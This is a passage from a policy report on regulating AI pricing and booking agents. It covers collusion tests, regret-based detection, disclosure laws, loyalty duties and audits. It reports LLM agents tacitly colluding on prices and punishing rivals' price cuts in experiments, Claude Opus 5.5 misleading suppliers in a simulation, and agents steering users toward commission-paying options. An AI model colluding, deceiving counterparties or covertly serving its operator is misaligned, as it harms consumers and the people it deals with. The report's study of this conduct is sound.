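In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington suggested a different kind of rule, a ban on pricing programs with properties that sustain supracompetitive prices. Courts look for communication between firms partly because they cannot see the strategies in managers' heads, but an investigator can read a pricing program or feed it data and see what it does. The obvious candidate for a ban is a program that keeps its price high while a rival does the same and punishes the rival for cutting its price.

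Harrington also set out how to identify such properties. Researchers would let learning programs compete in simulated markets until some markets ended with high prices and others with competitive ones. They would then look for properties common in the programs from the high-priced markets and rare in the others. Finally, they would rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden, to check that prices fell and that the ban did not hinder competition.

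To enforce a ban on punishment in the example, an authority would make one agent cut its price from 1.70 to 1.57 and watch how the other responds. A firm that cares only about current profit will also match part of a rival's cut, so the authority could not object to every response. It could object if the other agent matched the whole cut, as GPT-5.2 did in Tran and Yu's tests. But the ban would miss agents that overcharge without punishing anyone, which Tran and Yu also found.

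Language models are also harder to regulate this way than the programs Harrington had in mind, because they contain no readable pricing rule and a firm could pass a test with one prompt and then use another. Legislators might instead regulate the prompt. Keppo and colleagues tested an instruction to avoid collusion on GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price without the instruction and 29% less than the competitive price with it. The lower price left a margin of about 0.04 on a product that cost the seller 1, compared with 0.47 at the competitive price.

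Few firms would choose such a low margin, and Keppo and colleagues think checking which prompts firms use is impractical for now. Their result also may not show healthy competition, because two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents without the instruction ended up with margins just as low. The model may be bad at finding the competitive price.

Banning suspicious words in prompts would not work well. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two Gemini agents decide how much to produce of two products. With a neutral prompt about efficiency, each agent had taken over one product by the second round. With a prompt to dominate and undercut, they had only partly specialised by the fifth. A compliance officer looking for suspicious words would have worried about the second prompt, although the agents divided the products faster under the first. The experiment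 was very small, with ten rounds for each prompt, and specialising can also lower costs.

### Judging prices by regret

An authority could also ignore how an agent works and look at whether its prices make sense for a firm that is competing. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed a test that uses regret, the profit a seller gives up by not charging a better price. To calculate it, the authority keeps the rival's price fixed and finds the price that would have earned the seller most:

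regret = (profit at the best price) − (profit at the price charged)

When both firms charge 1.70, each earns 0.304 per potential customer. A firm that cut its price to about 1.57 would earn about 0.321 that round, so the regret from charging 1.70 is 0.017. The table gives the same calculation for other prices.

| Price both firms charge | Profit, each firm | Best price against that rival | Profit at the best price | Regret |
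|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.098 | 1.37 | 0.121 | 0.023 |
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 1.57 | 0.321 | 0.017 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1.66 | 0.410 | 0.073 |

A competing firm will sometimes have regret because it is still learning or demand has just changed. But if it keeps seeing that it could earn 6% more by cutting its price, it should eventually do so. When regret persists for months, the firm may be avoiding a price cut because it expects its rival to respond. The regret calculation leaves out that response, so persistent regret can show that something other than competition is keeping the price up.

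Hartline and colleagues use a version called calibrated regret. They group the rounds by the price the seller charged and check whether a different price would have earned more in each group. A hotel can still pass this check if it charges more on nights when it knows demand is strong, as long as each price is about right for the nights it is charged.

Persistent regret can also come from a badly built program. An agent that always charges 1.70 because its developer copied the wrong margin into the prompt has the same regret as one that is avoiding a price war. The table also shows that two firms stuck at 1.20 have more regret than two firms at 1.70, although their customers get a bargain. Failing the test is therefore not enough to establish collusion. An authority could tell the firm about its regret and see how it responds. A firm with a faulty program can usually earn more by fixing it,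 whereas coordinating firms would earn less if they started to compete.

The authority also needs to know the seller's costs. If each firm's cost were 1.26 instead of 1, the competitive price would be 1.70 and regret would be zero. A firm could therefore pass the test by exaggerating its costs, a weakness that Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge in a 2025 follow-up. They suggest limiting claimed costs to a range reasonable for the industry. For a shop reselling phone chargers, supplier invoices would give a narrow range. For an airline, the range would be easier to dispute, because much of the cost of a flight is the same whether or not one more seat is sold.

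Collecting the other data also has drawbacks. The authority has to estimate how much the seller would have sold at 1.57, so the seller's program must occasionally try other prices and record how likely it was to choose each one. Small amounts of regret are also hard to distinguish from chance. If a shop's daily profit at a constant price had a standard deviation of 20%, the shop would need about 175 days at each of two prices to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6% difference in profit. The rival might change its own price in that time, which would make the comparison harder.

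An authority would have to test every large seller in the market. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that a seller can lead a rival to near-monopoly prices even when the rival's program learns by minimizing regret and neither program uses threats. The rival's program responds sensibly to the prices it observes, so an authority that examined only the rival could conclude that the market was competitive.

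### Acting without an infringement

Some authorities can deal with coordination without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In the UK, the CMA can use a market investigation to remedy competition problems that coordination causes, without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding. It has to show that some feature of the market, which can include the firms' conduct, harms competition.

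In 2014, after a two-year investigation, the Competition Commission, a predecessor of the CMA, found that the structure of the British cement market and the producers' conduct made coordination likely. The Commission ordered Lafarge Tarmac to sell a cement plant. It also delayed the publication of production data and restricted the general letters in which producers announced price rises to customers. Producers had been able to use this information to monitor their rivals. An authority could similarly limit what pricing agents see about rivals.

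Germany has had a similar power since November 2023. Section 32f of its competition act lets the national competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, order remedies after a sector inquiry if it finds a significant and continuing disruption of competition. The section lists uniform or coordinated conduct as one possible cause. The authority can require firms to change their conduct or give others access to data and, as a last resort, make some firms sell parts of their business. It opened its first case under the section in 2025, on wholesale fuel.

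This approach suits the example better than a new prohibition does, because the authority can consider costs, entry and the agents' behaviour together, and choose a remedy for that market. But each investigation takes years. By the end of one, the firms may have replaced their agents several times, so an order about a particular model could be obsolete before it took effect. The firms also keep what they earned in the meantime, because a market investigation leads to neither fines nor compensation. The European Commission has no equivalent power. It considered one in 2020 but did not adopt it.

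### Making coordination harder

Legislators can also change the conditions in which agents compete, and Keppo's experiments suggest they could do this by limiting what agents know about rivals and encouraging firms to use different kinds of pricing software. Giving one seller less data removed most of the overcharge with DeepSeek agents, but with GPT-5-mini the overcharge fell only from 57% to 42%. A data limit that works with one model may therefore do little with another.

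Limiting data can also hurt customers. Keppo and colleagues cite research in which restricting firms' access to consumer data made consumers worse off, because the firms competed less closely for each of them. A landlord can use records of past rents to learn both what its competitors charge and what tenants are willing to pay, so a rule that hides those records may weaken both coordination and competition.

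Diversity is also hard to require by law. In Keppo's experiments, pairing a larger and a smaller model only delayed the high price, from an average of 195 rounds to 458. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program worked better, but a regulator could not reasonably order a shop to use worse software than its rival. A merger authority could at least ask whether a deal would put several competitors' prices under one system. Keppo and colleagues suggest it should also consider whether the merged firms would give their agents the same objectives.

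Online marketplaces could also direct customers towards cheaper sellers, which weakened collusion in work by Johnson and others (2023) that Keppo and colleagues cite. In the example, a seller that cut its price to 1.57 would then gain more customers than under the ordinary demand formula, so it would be more tempted to undercut. A marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale may have little reason to steer customers this way unless somebody requires it.

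Governments have also tried limiting how often firms can change prices. In Western Australia, petrol stations have to announce the next day's price and keep it for 24 hours. Rivals cannot respond to a price cut until the following day, which should make undercutting more profitable. But *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) found that stations in Perth, led by BP, gradually learned to raise prices together without any evident agreement. The scheme also published every station's price, so stations could easily follow one another. Limiting how often AI agents can change prices may work no better if they can still see everything their rivals do.

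### Waiting for evidence

Posner suggests seeing how aggressively firms use these algorithms, and how well the algorithms work in real markets, before deciding what to do. He also suspects it will be hard to distinguish reasonable pricing algorithms from those that take rivals' prices into account. SCOCAblog similarly concludes that waiting may be the most realistic course for California. Better evidence could lead to a better rule, and researchers may find ways to see why a model chose a price.

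The case for waiting to legislate is stronger than it may appear from the experiments. Models differ greatly in how they set prices, and a rule based on GPT-4's behaviour in 2024 might not have suited the models that replaced it. A legislature acting now would also rely mostly on evidence from simulated markets.

But waiting does not itself produce evidence. If firms do not keep their agents' prompts and logs, an authority in 2029 will not be able to tell why prices rose in 2026. SCOCAblog also warns that regulation could become politically or technically harder once firms depend on the software. A legislature that wants to wait should therefore probably require firms to keep records and give an authority the power to request them. That would cost much less than a ban and be useful whichever rule the legislature later chose.

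### Comparing the errors

Suppose the price in the two-firm market rises from 1.47 to 1.70. This could happen because a supplier has raised each firm's cost from 1 to 1.26 and the firms are still competing, or because the agents have learned not to undercut each other while costs are unchanged. Customers see the same price either way. The table gives the likely result under each rule.

| Rule | Costs rose, firms compete | Costs unchanged, agents coordinate |
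|---|---|---|
| AB 325 | Lawful | Lawful |
| New York's landlord rule, extended to all goods | Unlawful if both follow a shared tool | Unlawful if both follow a shared tool |
| Ban on programs that punish price cuts | Lawful if responses to cuts are moderate | Unlawful only if the agents punish cuts |
| Regret test | Pass if the authority accepts the true cost | Fail |
| Market investigation | Probably no remedy | Remedy for the future, no penalty |
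| Waiting | No intervention | Overcharge continues |

If an authority wrongly made the competing firms return to a price of 1.47, each would earn about 0.10 per potential customer instead of 0.19. A firm with high rent or wages might have to close, leaving customers with less choice. Fearing an investigation, other firms would delay price rises when their costs went up or avoid matching rivals' prices. If the authority wrongly took no action against the coordinating agents, about 87% of potential customers would keep buying and pay 0.23 too much each, and about 7% would stop buying.

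Economists in the Chicago School tradition, which has strongly influenced American antitrust law, consider mistaken intervention the worse error because they expect high prices to attract new sellers, whereas a bad legal rule can last for decades. SCOCAblog notes that they also see possible benefits in algorithmic pricing, such as a better match between supply and demand. But new sellers may not bring prices down, since one using simple repricing software may just follow the agents' high price, as in the test by Bichler and colleagues.

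A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 325 on efficiency grounds. It told legislators that retailers, banks, airlines and others use pricing algorithms to save money and respond to demand, and that the bill would take companies "back to pre-technological times". The coalition was right that most of these uses are harmless. The California Assembly's analysis repeats the coalition's complaint that the bill banned tools trained on vaguely defined non-public data, but the legislature had already removed that ban. The final act also does not restrict a retailer that uses a pricing tool independently and puts no pressure on anyone else.

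The efficiency argument is strongest against rules that cover public prices, because a shop needs to see its rivals' prices to compete, and much weaker against limits on using rivals' confidential data. A hotel can forecast demand from its own bookings. Seeing a competitor's bookings might make that forecast more accurate, but it would also give the hotel a way to avoid competing. Legislators can restrict the use of such data without first settling how often agents coordinate on their own. Where agents arrive at prices by watching one another's public prices, the evidence so far supports giving authorities the power to investigate a market and change how it works, with regret as one reason to open an investigation, but it does not yet support fining a firm because its agent failed to undercut a rival.

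## Deciding what must be disclosed, and to whom

A hotel that raises its rates by following a rival's public prices has probably not broken antitrust law, but it may break consumer law if its agent misleads a guest about the cost or condition of the room. A firm that uses agents may have to disclose four things: that an agent is acting, that an algorithm used personal data to set the price, the material facts of the deal, and whose interests the agent serves. Disclosing one does not excuse the firm from disclosing the others, so an agent that identifies itself as software may still have to tell a buyer that a drill's battery is failing.

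| What to disclose | Who owes it | To whom | When and in what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is acting | In the EU, usually the vendor; under US state laws, the business using the agent | Any person the agent deals with | By the first exchange, within the conversation |
| Personal data set the price | The seller | Consumers | Beside the price in New York; before the contract in the EU |
| Material facts of the deal | The seller | Mainly consumers; any buyer if silence would make a statement misleading | Before the buyer decides, in plain words |
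| Whose interests the agent serves | The firm offering the agent | Its user, and people the agent contacts | With the recommendation, before the user chooses |

The EU comes closest to imposing all four by legislation. The UK relies mostly on general consumer law, and the United States on general law and a few state statutes.

### General law on misleading statements

In English law, a buyer can claim for misrepresentation if a false statement of fact led them into a contract. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the seller must pay damages unless it proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A half-truth can count as a false statement, as in *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), where a seller of land said its farms were let but did not mention that the tenants had given notice to leave.

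A true statement can also become misleading before the buyer signs. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice stated its income accurately in January. He then fell ill, and by May, when the buyer signed, most of the income had gone. The court held that he should have corrected the figure. An agent that negotiates for several weeks could make the same mistake if it no longer has its earlier messages in memory. A firm can guard against this by storing each factual claim the agent makes and checking them all against current data before the sale.

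In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, and it does not have to prove intent. But the FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, according to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In 2024, for example, the FTC acted against DoNotPay for overstating what its "AI lawyer" could do. How it would treat an agent that quietly favours its owner's products is still unclear.

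The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from omitting material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has a similar rule and is stricter about offers that state a price. A seller that leaves the total price out of such an offer breaks the law whether or not the omission changed anyone's decision.

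The CMA's March 2026 guidance applies these duties to agents. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* says the guidance is not legally binding but indicates how the CMA will probably use its powers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the CMA can use its new direct enforcement powers against conduct by agents as it can against conduct by people. Fines can reach 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover.

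The CMA expects somebody with appropriate experience to review an agent's conversations regularly. If the agent keeps giving customers wrong information about a product or their cancellation rights, the firm should correct the prompts or workflow quickly. A notice on the website that the agent may make mistakes would not replace these steps, because a customer who gets a clear answer has little reason to doubt it.

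### Notice that an agent is acting

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required the provider of an AI system to design it so that people know they are interacting with AI. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, so it is normally the vendor. A hotel that just buys a booking agent does not have this duty, but one that builds its own agent does, as does one that modifies a bought agent, for instance with new training data, and then runs it under the hotel's name.

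The EU amended the act just before this rule took effect. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the chatbot rule, according to the trade publication Net Influencer. The Omnibus also set a deadline of 2 December 2026, now past, for older systems to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine for most companies at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

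The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call for an agent to disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Article 50(1) of the AI Act mentions only the first, and the guidelines are not binding, so a court could decide that an agent need not name the person or firm behind it.

The duty protects businesses too, as long as a person is involved. If a purchasing agent emails a clerk at a steel supplier, the clerk should learn that an AI system wrote the email. If the supplier's own agent handles the email and no person is meant to see it, Article 50(1) does not apply. Vendors often cannot know in advance who will read their agents' messages, so the European Commission wants an agent in that position to identify itself as AI whenever a person is reasonably likely to read them.

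A greeting in the chat or a clear label at the top of an email will usually be enough. The Commission rejects notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, vague words such as "assistant", and general announcements that a website's services use AI. The agent must also say it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused. Reminders are probably necessary during long or risky conversations, such as those about insurance or a complaint.

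The provider can omit the notice if it is obvious that the agent is an AI, but the Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases where there is almost no doubt. The exception covers a procurement assistant for trained staff but not a helpdesk chatbot on a public website. No notice is needed when employees use AI to draft messages that they properly review and send themselves, but merely being able to review the messages is not enough.

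American state laws require less. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose this only if the customer clearly asks. In high-risk interactions, such as giving personalised financial or medical advice, members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked. The law is due to expire in July 2027. Utah also bars firms from defending against a consumer protection claim by arguing that the AI made the statement at issue.

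California's 2018 bot law applies only if someone uses a bot intending to mislead a person about its artificial identity, in order to deceive that person about the content of the communication and encourage a sale or influence a vote. A shop might break this law if it named its agent "Emma" and had it invent a personal recommendation, but probably not if it just left the agent unlabelled. California's newer law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, excludes bots that firms use only for customer service.

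The UK has no specific statute on the subject. The CMA tells firms to let customers know they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, and not to exaggerate AI's role in a service.

Many vendors had documented no such notice before the EU rule took effect. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent told users or outsiders by default that they were dealing with AI. The paper treats this as evidence that most agents do not disclose it, but the researchers read documents and did not test the agents' behavior, so some of the 21 may well have disclosed that they were AI. The researchers invited corrections from every company and received substantive comments on only four agents.

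Outsiders would also have had trouble recognising some of the agents from their web traffic. Six of the 30 identified themselves to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser, and the company Browser Use advertised that its agent browsed "like a human". Seven published stable identifiers that a website could check. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could verify their origin.

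Staufer and colleagues also found that platforms for building business agents generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent. This fits the American state laws but not Article 50(1). A vendor in the EU cannot meet its own duty just by putting a clause in a hotel's contract, because the agent it delivers must already be able to give the notice.

### Prices based on personal data

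New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires sellers to display this sentence near a price that an algorithm set using a consumer's personal data: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". A hotel must display it if its algorithm charges a guest more because of her past bookings, but not if it charges everyone more on Saturdays. The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. The act exempts some insurers and financial institutions, and certain discounts for subscribers.

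The National Retail Federation, a trade group, argued that the act forced retailers to speak against their will and made an ordinary practice sound sinister. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed its challenge in October 2025 because he considered the required disclosure factual and reasonably related to the state's interest in informing consumers. The act took effect that November. A year later, another judge in the same court blocked New York's rule on landlords who follow software recommendations. American states will probably find it easier to require a factual notice than to forbid sellers from using software recommendations.

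The sentence is accurate but gives the customer little to act on. One guest might see $210 for a room and another $180, with the same sentence beside both prices, and neither could tell who was paying more. A more useful notice would also show the price a new customer would see.

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive similarly requires online sellers to tell consumers, before they buy, if the price was personalised through automated decision-making. Like New York's rule, it does not cover prices that change only with general demand. Sellers do not have to explain which data affected the price or whether the price went up. The UK has not copied this rule, although hiding the fact that a price is personalised could still be a misleading omission there.

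Colorado focuses on decisions about people rather than ordinary prices. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI law. The new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's access to, eligibility for or compensation in listed areas, including employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. It would cover a landlord's agent that rejects a tenant, but not a shop's agent that quotes a price for a charger.

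A business must give notice when the consumer encounters the technology. The *Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor* explains that a prominent notice on an online application page can be enough. If the decision goes against the consumer, the business has 30 days to describe the technology's role in plain language. The consumer can then correct factual errors in the data and ask for a meaningful human review. Developers must also give deployers documents on the technology's known limitations, which could include a tendency to omit certain facts.

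The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions from that date. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the business gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general sues.

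### Whether notices help customers

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of disclosing a chatbot's identity to more than 6,200 customers whom a Chinese financial company phoned to offer a loan renewal. When customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as many loans as the company's best human callers. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%, and customers considered it less knowledgeable and less sympathetic, although the software was the same.

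Under the CMA's test, a British firm with results like these would have to tell its customers, because the information clearly affects their decisions. The experiment shows why a sales department might prefer not to tell them. But it does not show that the customers who hung up made better decisions, since some may have turned down a loan that suited them. People have also grown more used to AI since 2019, so the effect may now be smaller.

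Notices about conflicts of interest have had worse results. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose how they were paid, they exaggerated more. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and earned less than volunteers whose advisers had hidden the same conflict.

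The researchers suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning. It is unknown whether a language model would do the same, but a firm could test this by comparing how often its agent recommends the higher-commission product with and without disclosing the commission.

Customers can also feel pressure to accept advice after an adviser discloses a conflict of interest. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted a conflicted adviser less but followed the advice more often, partly because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The effect weakened when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Customers may worry less about offending software, and an AI booking agent can let them decide in private and change their minds later.

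The form of the notice also matters. Two FTC economists, Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), showed more than 500 recent mortgage customers descriptions of competing loans, some of which included the broker's commission. Seeing the commission led many customers to choose a more expensive loan, because they focused on it instead of the total cost. An agent that discloses its commission should therefore show it next to the full price of each option.

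### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure cannot solve the problem of an agent with divided interests. Customers need time, attention and skill to evaluate a conflict of interest, and an alternative to switch to. An agent may also act without asking for approval, so its user never sees the options it rejected. They cite Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other websites. Its users do not learn how it weighs Amazon's products, profit margins and advertising relationships against their own interests.

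They propose a duty of loyalty like the one a lawyer owes a client. The duty would fall on the developer and deployer, since software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. These companies would have to:

- disclose referral fees and other commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- prevent the agent from steering users towards the companies' own or partners' products in ways that materially harm users' interests;
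- use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Courts would probably not create this duty on their own. The law treats software as its user's tool. An agency relationship also normally requires the client to control the agent's actions, and users of commercial agents do not do so directly. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to impose the duty, but only for tasks that a user has delegated. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would prohibit providers registered under it from benefiting at their users' expense.

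In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to similar duties for social media companies because directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns its money by influencing users, its managers cannot easily put users first. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that health care and finance firms already balance such duties. That is true, but those firms are also licensed and supervised, unlike most shopping agents.

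The proposal would start with health care and finance, which makes it easier to introduce but leaves out two of the brief's examples, Amazon's shopping agent and the travel agent that books an expensive partner hotel. It is also hard to say when steering materially harms a user. Reasonable people will disagree, for example, about whether an agent harms a user by picking a hotel that costs €5 more and is a little closer to the station.

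A strict duty could change who pays for agents, since hotels' commissions can fund an agent that is free to use. When the UK stopped advisers from taking commission on most retail investments at the end of 2012, customers had to pay fees instead. A government review in 2016 found that mainly wealthier people could afford good financial advice. A ban on commission for agents that book travel would cost each customer much less, but some might still prefer a free agent with a conflict of interest.

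A duty of loyalty to the user also does not protect the people on the other side of the deal. In Andon Labs' simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 misled suppliers while buying for its own business, and a court might even consider that loyal. A lawyer may not lie to the other side for a client, and a duty of loyalty for agents would need the same limit.

Disclosure and loyalty overlap, since the first requirement on the HAI list is a disclosure. For ordinary purchases, legislators could adopt only the rule against harmful steering and define it narrowly. For example, an agent that claims to find the best deal could be required to ignore commissions when it ranks results. An authority could test this by changing the commissions and checking whether the order changes.

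### Investors

A company that sells or uses agents may also mislead its shareholders. Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice agent to take drive-through orders and claimed that it removed the need for staff to do so. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that people had to help with the vast majority of orders. In April 2025, prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud, alleging that he told investors AI completed purchases that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made by hand.

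Leaving out an agent's known limits is harder to punish than inventing abilities. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, but a half-truth does. Suppose a retailer's tests found that its sales agent denied a known defect in 15% of conversations. The retailer could generally omit this from a report that did not discuss the agent, but investors would have a much better claim if the report praised the agent's accuracy. In the EU and the UK, a listed company must promptly announce precise non-public information that would probably move its share price. This could include the discovery that its main sales agent had misled thousands of customers.

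### What rivals can learn

Information for customers can also help sellers coordinate. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that ready-mixed concrete producers actually charged, hoping that buyers would bargain harder. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. Producers had previously kept their discounts to customers confidential. Once the prices were published, each producer could see its rivals' discounts and detect undercutting more easily.

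Publishing prices can weaken or strengthen competition. Luco (2019) found that a Chilean website listing petrol prices raised stations' margins by 9% on average, with smaller increases where drivers searched more. Ater and Rigbi (2023) found that prices fell by 4% to 5% when Israel made supermarkets publish them. The result seems to depend on whether customers or competitors make more use of the information. Pricing agents can already monitor every price advertised online, so publishing those prices again adds little risk, but publishing discounts and negotiated prices adds more.

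Publishing the rule behind a price may be riskier still. Suppose one of the phone-charger shops had to disclose that its agent matches any price cut within a minute and otherwise charges £15. Its rival would know, without having to test it, that undercutting would be unprofitable. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even if they meet only once. A shop's program could charge £15 if its rival's published program was identical, and £11 otherwise. Neither shop would gain by switching to a program that undercut the other.

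Announcing future prices can also create legal trouble. Container shipping companies used to publish their intended price increases on their websites weeks in advance. The European Commission was concerned that this helped the companies coordinate, and in 2016 the companies agreed to stop publishing increases in that form.

Legislators can reduce the conflict by choosing a different audience for each kind of information.

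| Information | Customer | Public | Regulator on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price of this offer | Yes | Advertised prices only | Yes |
| Whether personal data changed the price | Yes | General description | Yes, with the data used |
| Defects and commissions | Yes | Yes, where they affect many customers | Yes |
| How the agent responds to rivals' prices | No | No | Yes |
| Planned prices, costs and prompts | No | No | Yes |

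When companies disclose information only to a regulator, journalists and academics cannot check it, and a regulator with few technical staff may never examine it. Authorities could allow some outside scrutiny by publishing older or combined data. RealPage's settlement, with its limits on recent and local rental data, is a possible model. Reports of serious incidents would follow the same division between public and confidential information.

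### A hotel booking on commission

Suppose a company called Harbour Travel offers a booking agent in the EU. Ana asks it for the cheapest quiet hotel in central Lisbon for two nights. The agent searches 60 hotels that pay Harbour commission. The Alba costs €205 and pays 5%, or €10.25. The Miramar costs €240 and pays 15%, or €36. Builders are working next to the Miramar. The hotel also used Ana's past bookings to set her price. If Ana chooses the Miramar over the Alba, she pays €35 more and Harbour earns €25.75 more.

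Before it searches, the agent should write:

> I'm an AI agent run by Harbour Travel. I'll search for you, but hotels pay Harbour a commission when you book. I search only 60 Lisbon hotels, all of which pay this commission. I list results by total price.

It should present the results like this:

> The Alba costs €205 for two nights and matches what you asked for. Harbour would earn €10.25. The Miramar costs €240. The hotel set this price automatically, using your past bookings. Builders are working next door from 8 a.m. on weekdays, so it may be noisy. Harbour would earn €36. Both prices include all taxes and fees.

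If Ana then asks it to arrange a late arrival, the agent should begin its email to the hotel's reception with:

> I'm an AI agent run by Harbour Travel, writing on behalf of your guest Ana Costa.

These messages reflect several rules. Article 50 requires the notice that Ana is dealing with AI, and the Commission's guidelines also call for the names in the email. The price and the building work are material facts. The Miramar must disclose that it personalised the price, so it has to tell Harbour. EU consumer law also requires Harbour to explain the main factors behind its ranking and to disclose any payment for a higher position. In the UK, the CMA expects a deal-comparison agent to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers.

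General consumer law does not usually require a business to disclose the exact commission. Harbour could leave out the two amounts if it made clear that hotels pay it commission and that the amounts differ. Disclosing them is probably better here, because Ana sees them beside the total prices and can tell that the cheaper hotel earns Harbour less.

For a customer in New York, the page would have to show the state's required sentence, word for word, beside the Miramar's price. An FTC rule in force since May 2025 also requires hotels and booking sites to show the total price, including mandatory fees. The FTC's endorsement guides call for disclosing connections that could affect a recommendation's credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guides should cover agents, but the FTC has not yet shown whether it will apply them to agents.

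None of these messages would allow the agent to recommend the Miramar as the best match. Ana asked for the cheapest quiet hotel, and the Miramar is neither the cheapest nor quiet. If the agent may pay without asking her, she might not read the messages until after the booking. Harbour should therefore have the agent stop for approval whenever its choice costs more than another match or conflicts with something she asked for.

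Harbour must also limit what it tells the hotels. The agent should not reveal that Ana was willing to pay €300. It may mention that she has a cheaper offer, as any customer could when bargaining. But if Harbour's agents regularly passed each hotel's unpublished rates to the others, the hotels could use Harbour to monitor one another, and Harbour could become the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

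## Auditing agents before and during use

Harbour Travel can put the right notices in its booking agent's instructions, but it won't know whether Ana sees them until somebody checks what the agent does. An audit is an organised check of this kind. The steps below are in order, and the first four happen before the agent starts work.

| Step | A sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| List the agents and their powers | An agent that should only suggest prices can also change them |
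| Trace what data goes in and where outputs go | Nobody knows whether a vendor's rates draw on rivals' bookings |
| Review prompts and objectives | The prompt asks for higher margins and sets no limits on how to get them |
| Test in simulated markets and conversations | Prices settle above the competitive level, or the agent denies a known defect |
| Set limits and a stop mechanism | Staff have to phone the vendor to stop the agent |
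| Keep logs | The log shows a price but not the prompt and data behind it |
| Repeat after every model or prompt change | The latest test results are for a model the firm no longer uses |
| Report incidents | The firm learns of a problem from a customer or a journalist |

American companies have a particular reason to audit their agents well, because federal prosecutors consider a company's antitrust compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it and what sentence to recommend. The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs in Criminal Antitrust Investigations* (2024) lists the questions they ask. The guidance is not binding, but the department's civil lawyers consider many of the same factors. Prosecutors ask whether the company assessed the antitrust risk of an AI tool when it introduced it, whether compliance staff took part and understand the tool,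 and how quickly the company can detect and correct the tool's bad decisions. They also ask whether compliance staff have technology comparable to that of other departments. A hotel would struggle to show this if its agent changed rates every hour while one lawyer reviewed a spreadsheet every month.

### Listing agents and tracing data

Suppose a hotel chain has one agent that sets room rates, one that answers guests and one that buys supplies. For each agent, the auditor records who is responsible for it, which model and vendor it uses, how much money it can commit and whom it can contact. An agent's powers matter more than its name, because a guest-service agent that can offer a 10% discount also sets prices, and a purchasing agent that can send email can write to a rival hotel.

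Simple repricing software belongs on the list too. The US Department of Justice's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow human-written rules, but the department also asks about "algorithmic revenue management software".

Glad told companies to find out what data goes into their pricing and purchasing tools and where the outputs go. If a tool pools competitors' non-public data, he said, the company should document why this is or is not lawful. He suspects that some companies' AI governance processes check for privacy, security and bias problems but not for whether a tool helps competitors coordinate.

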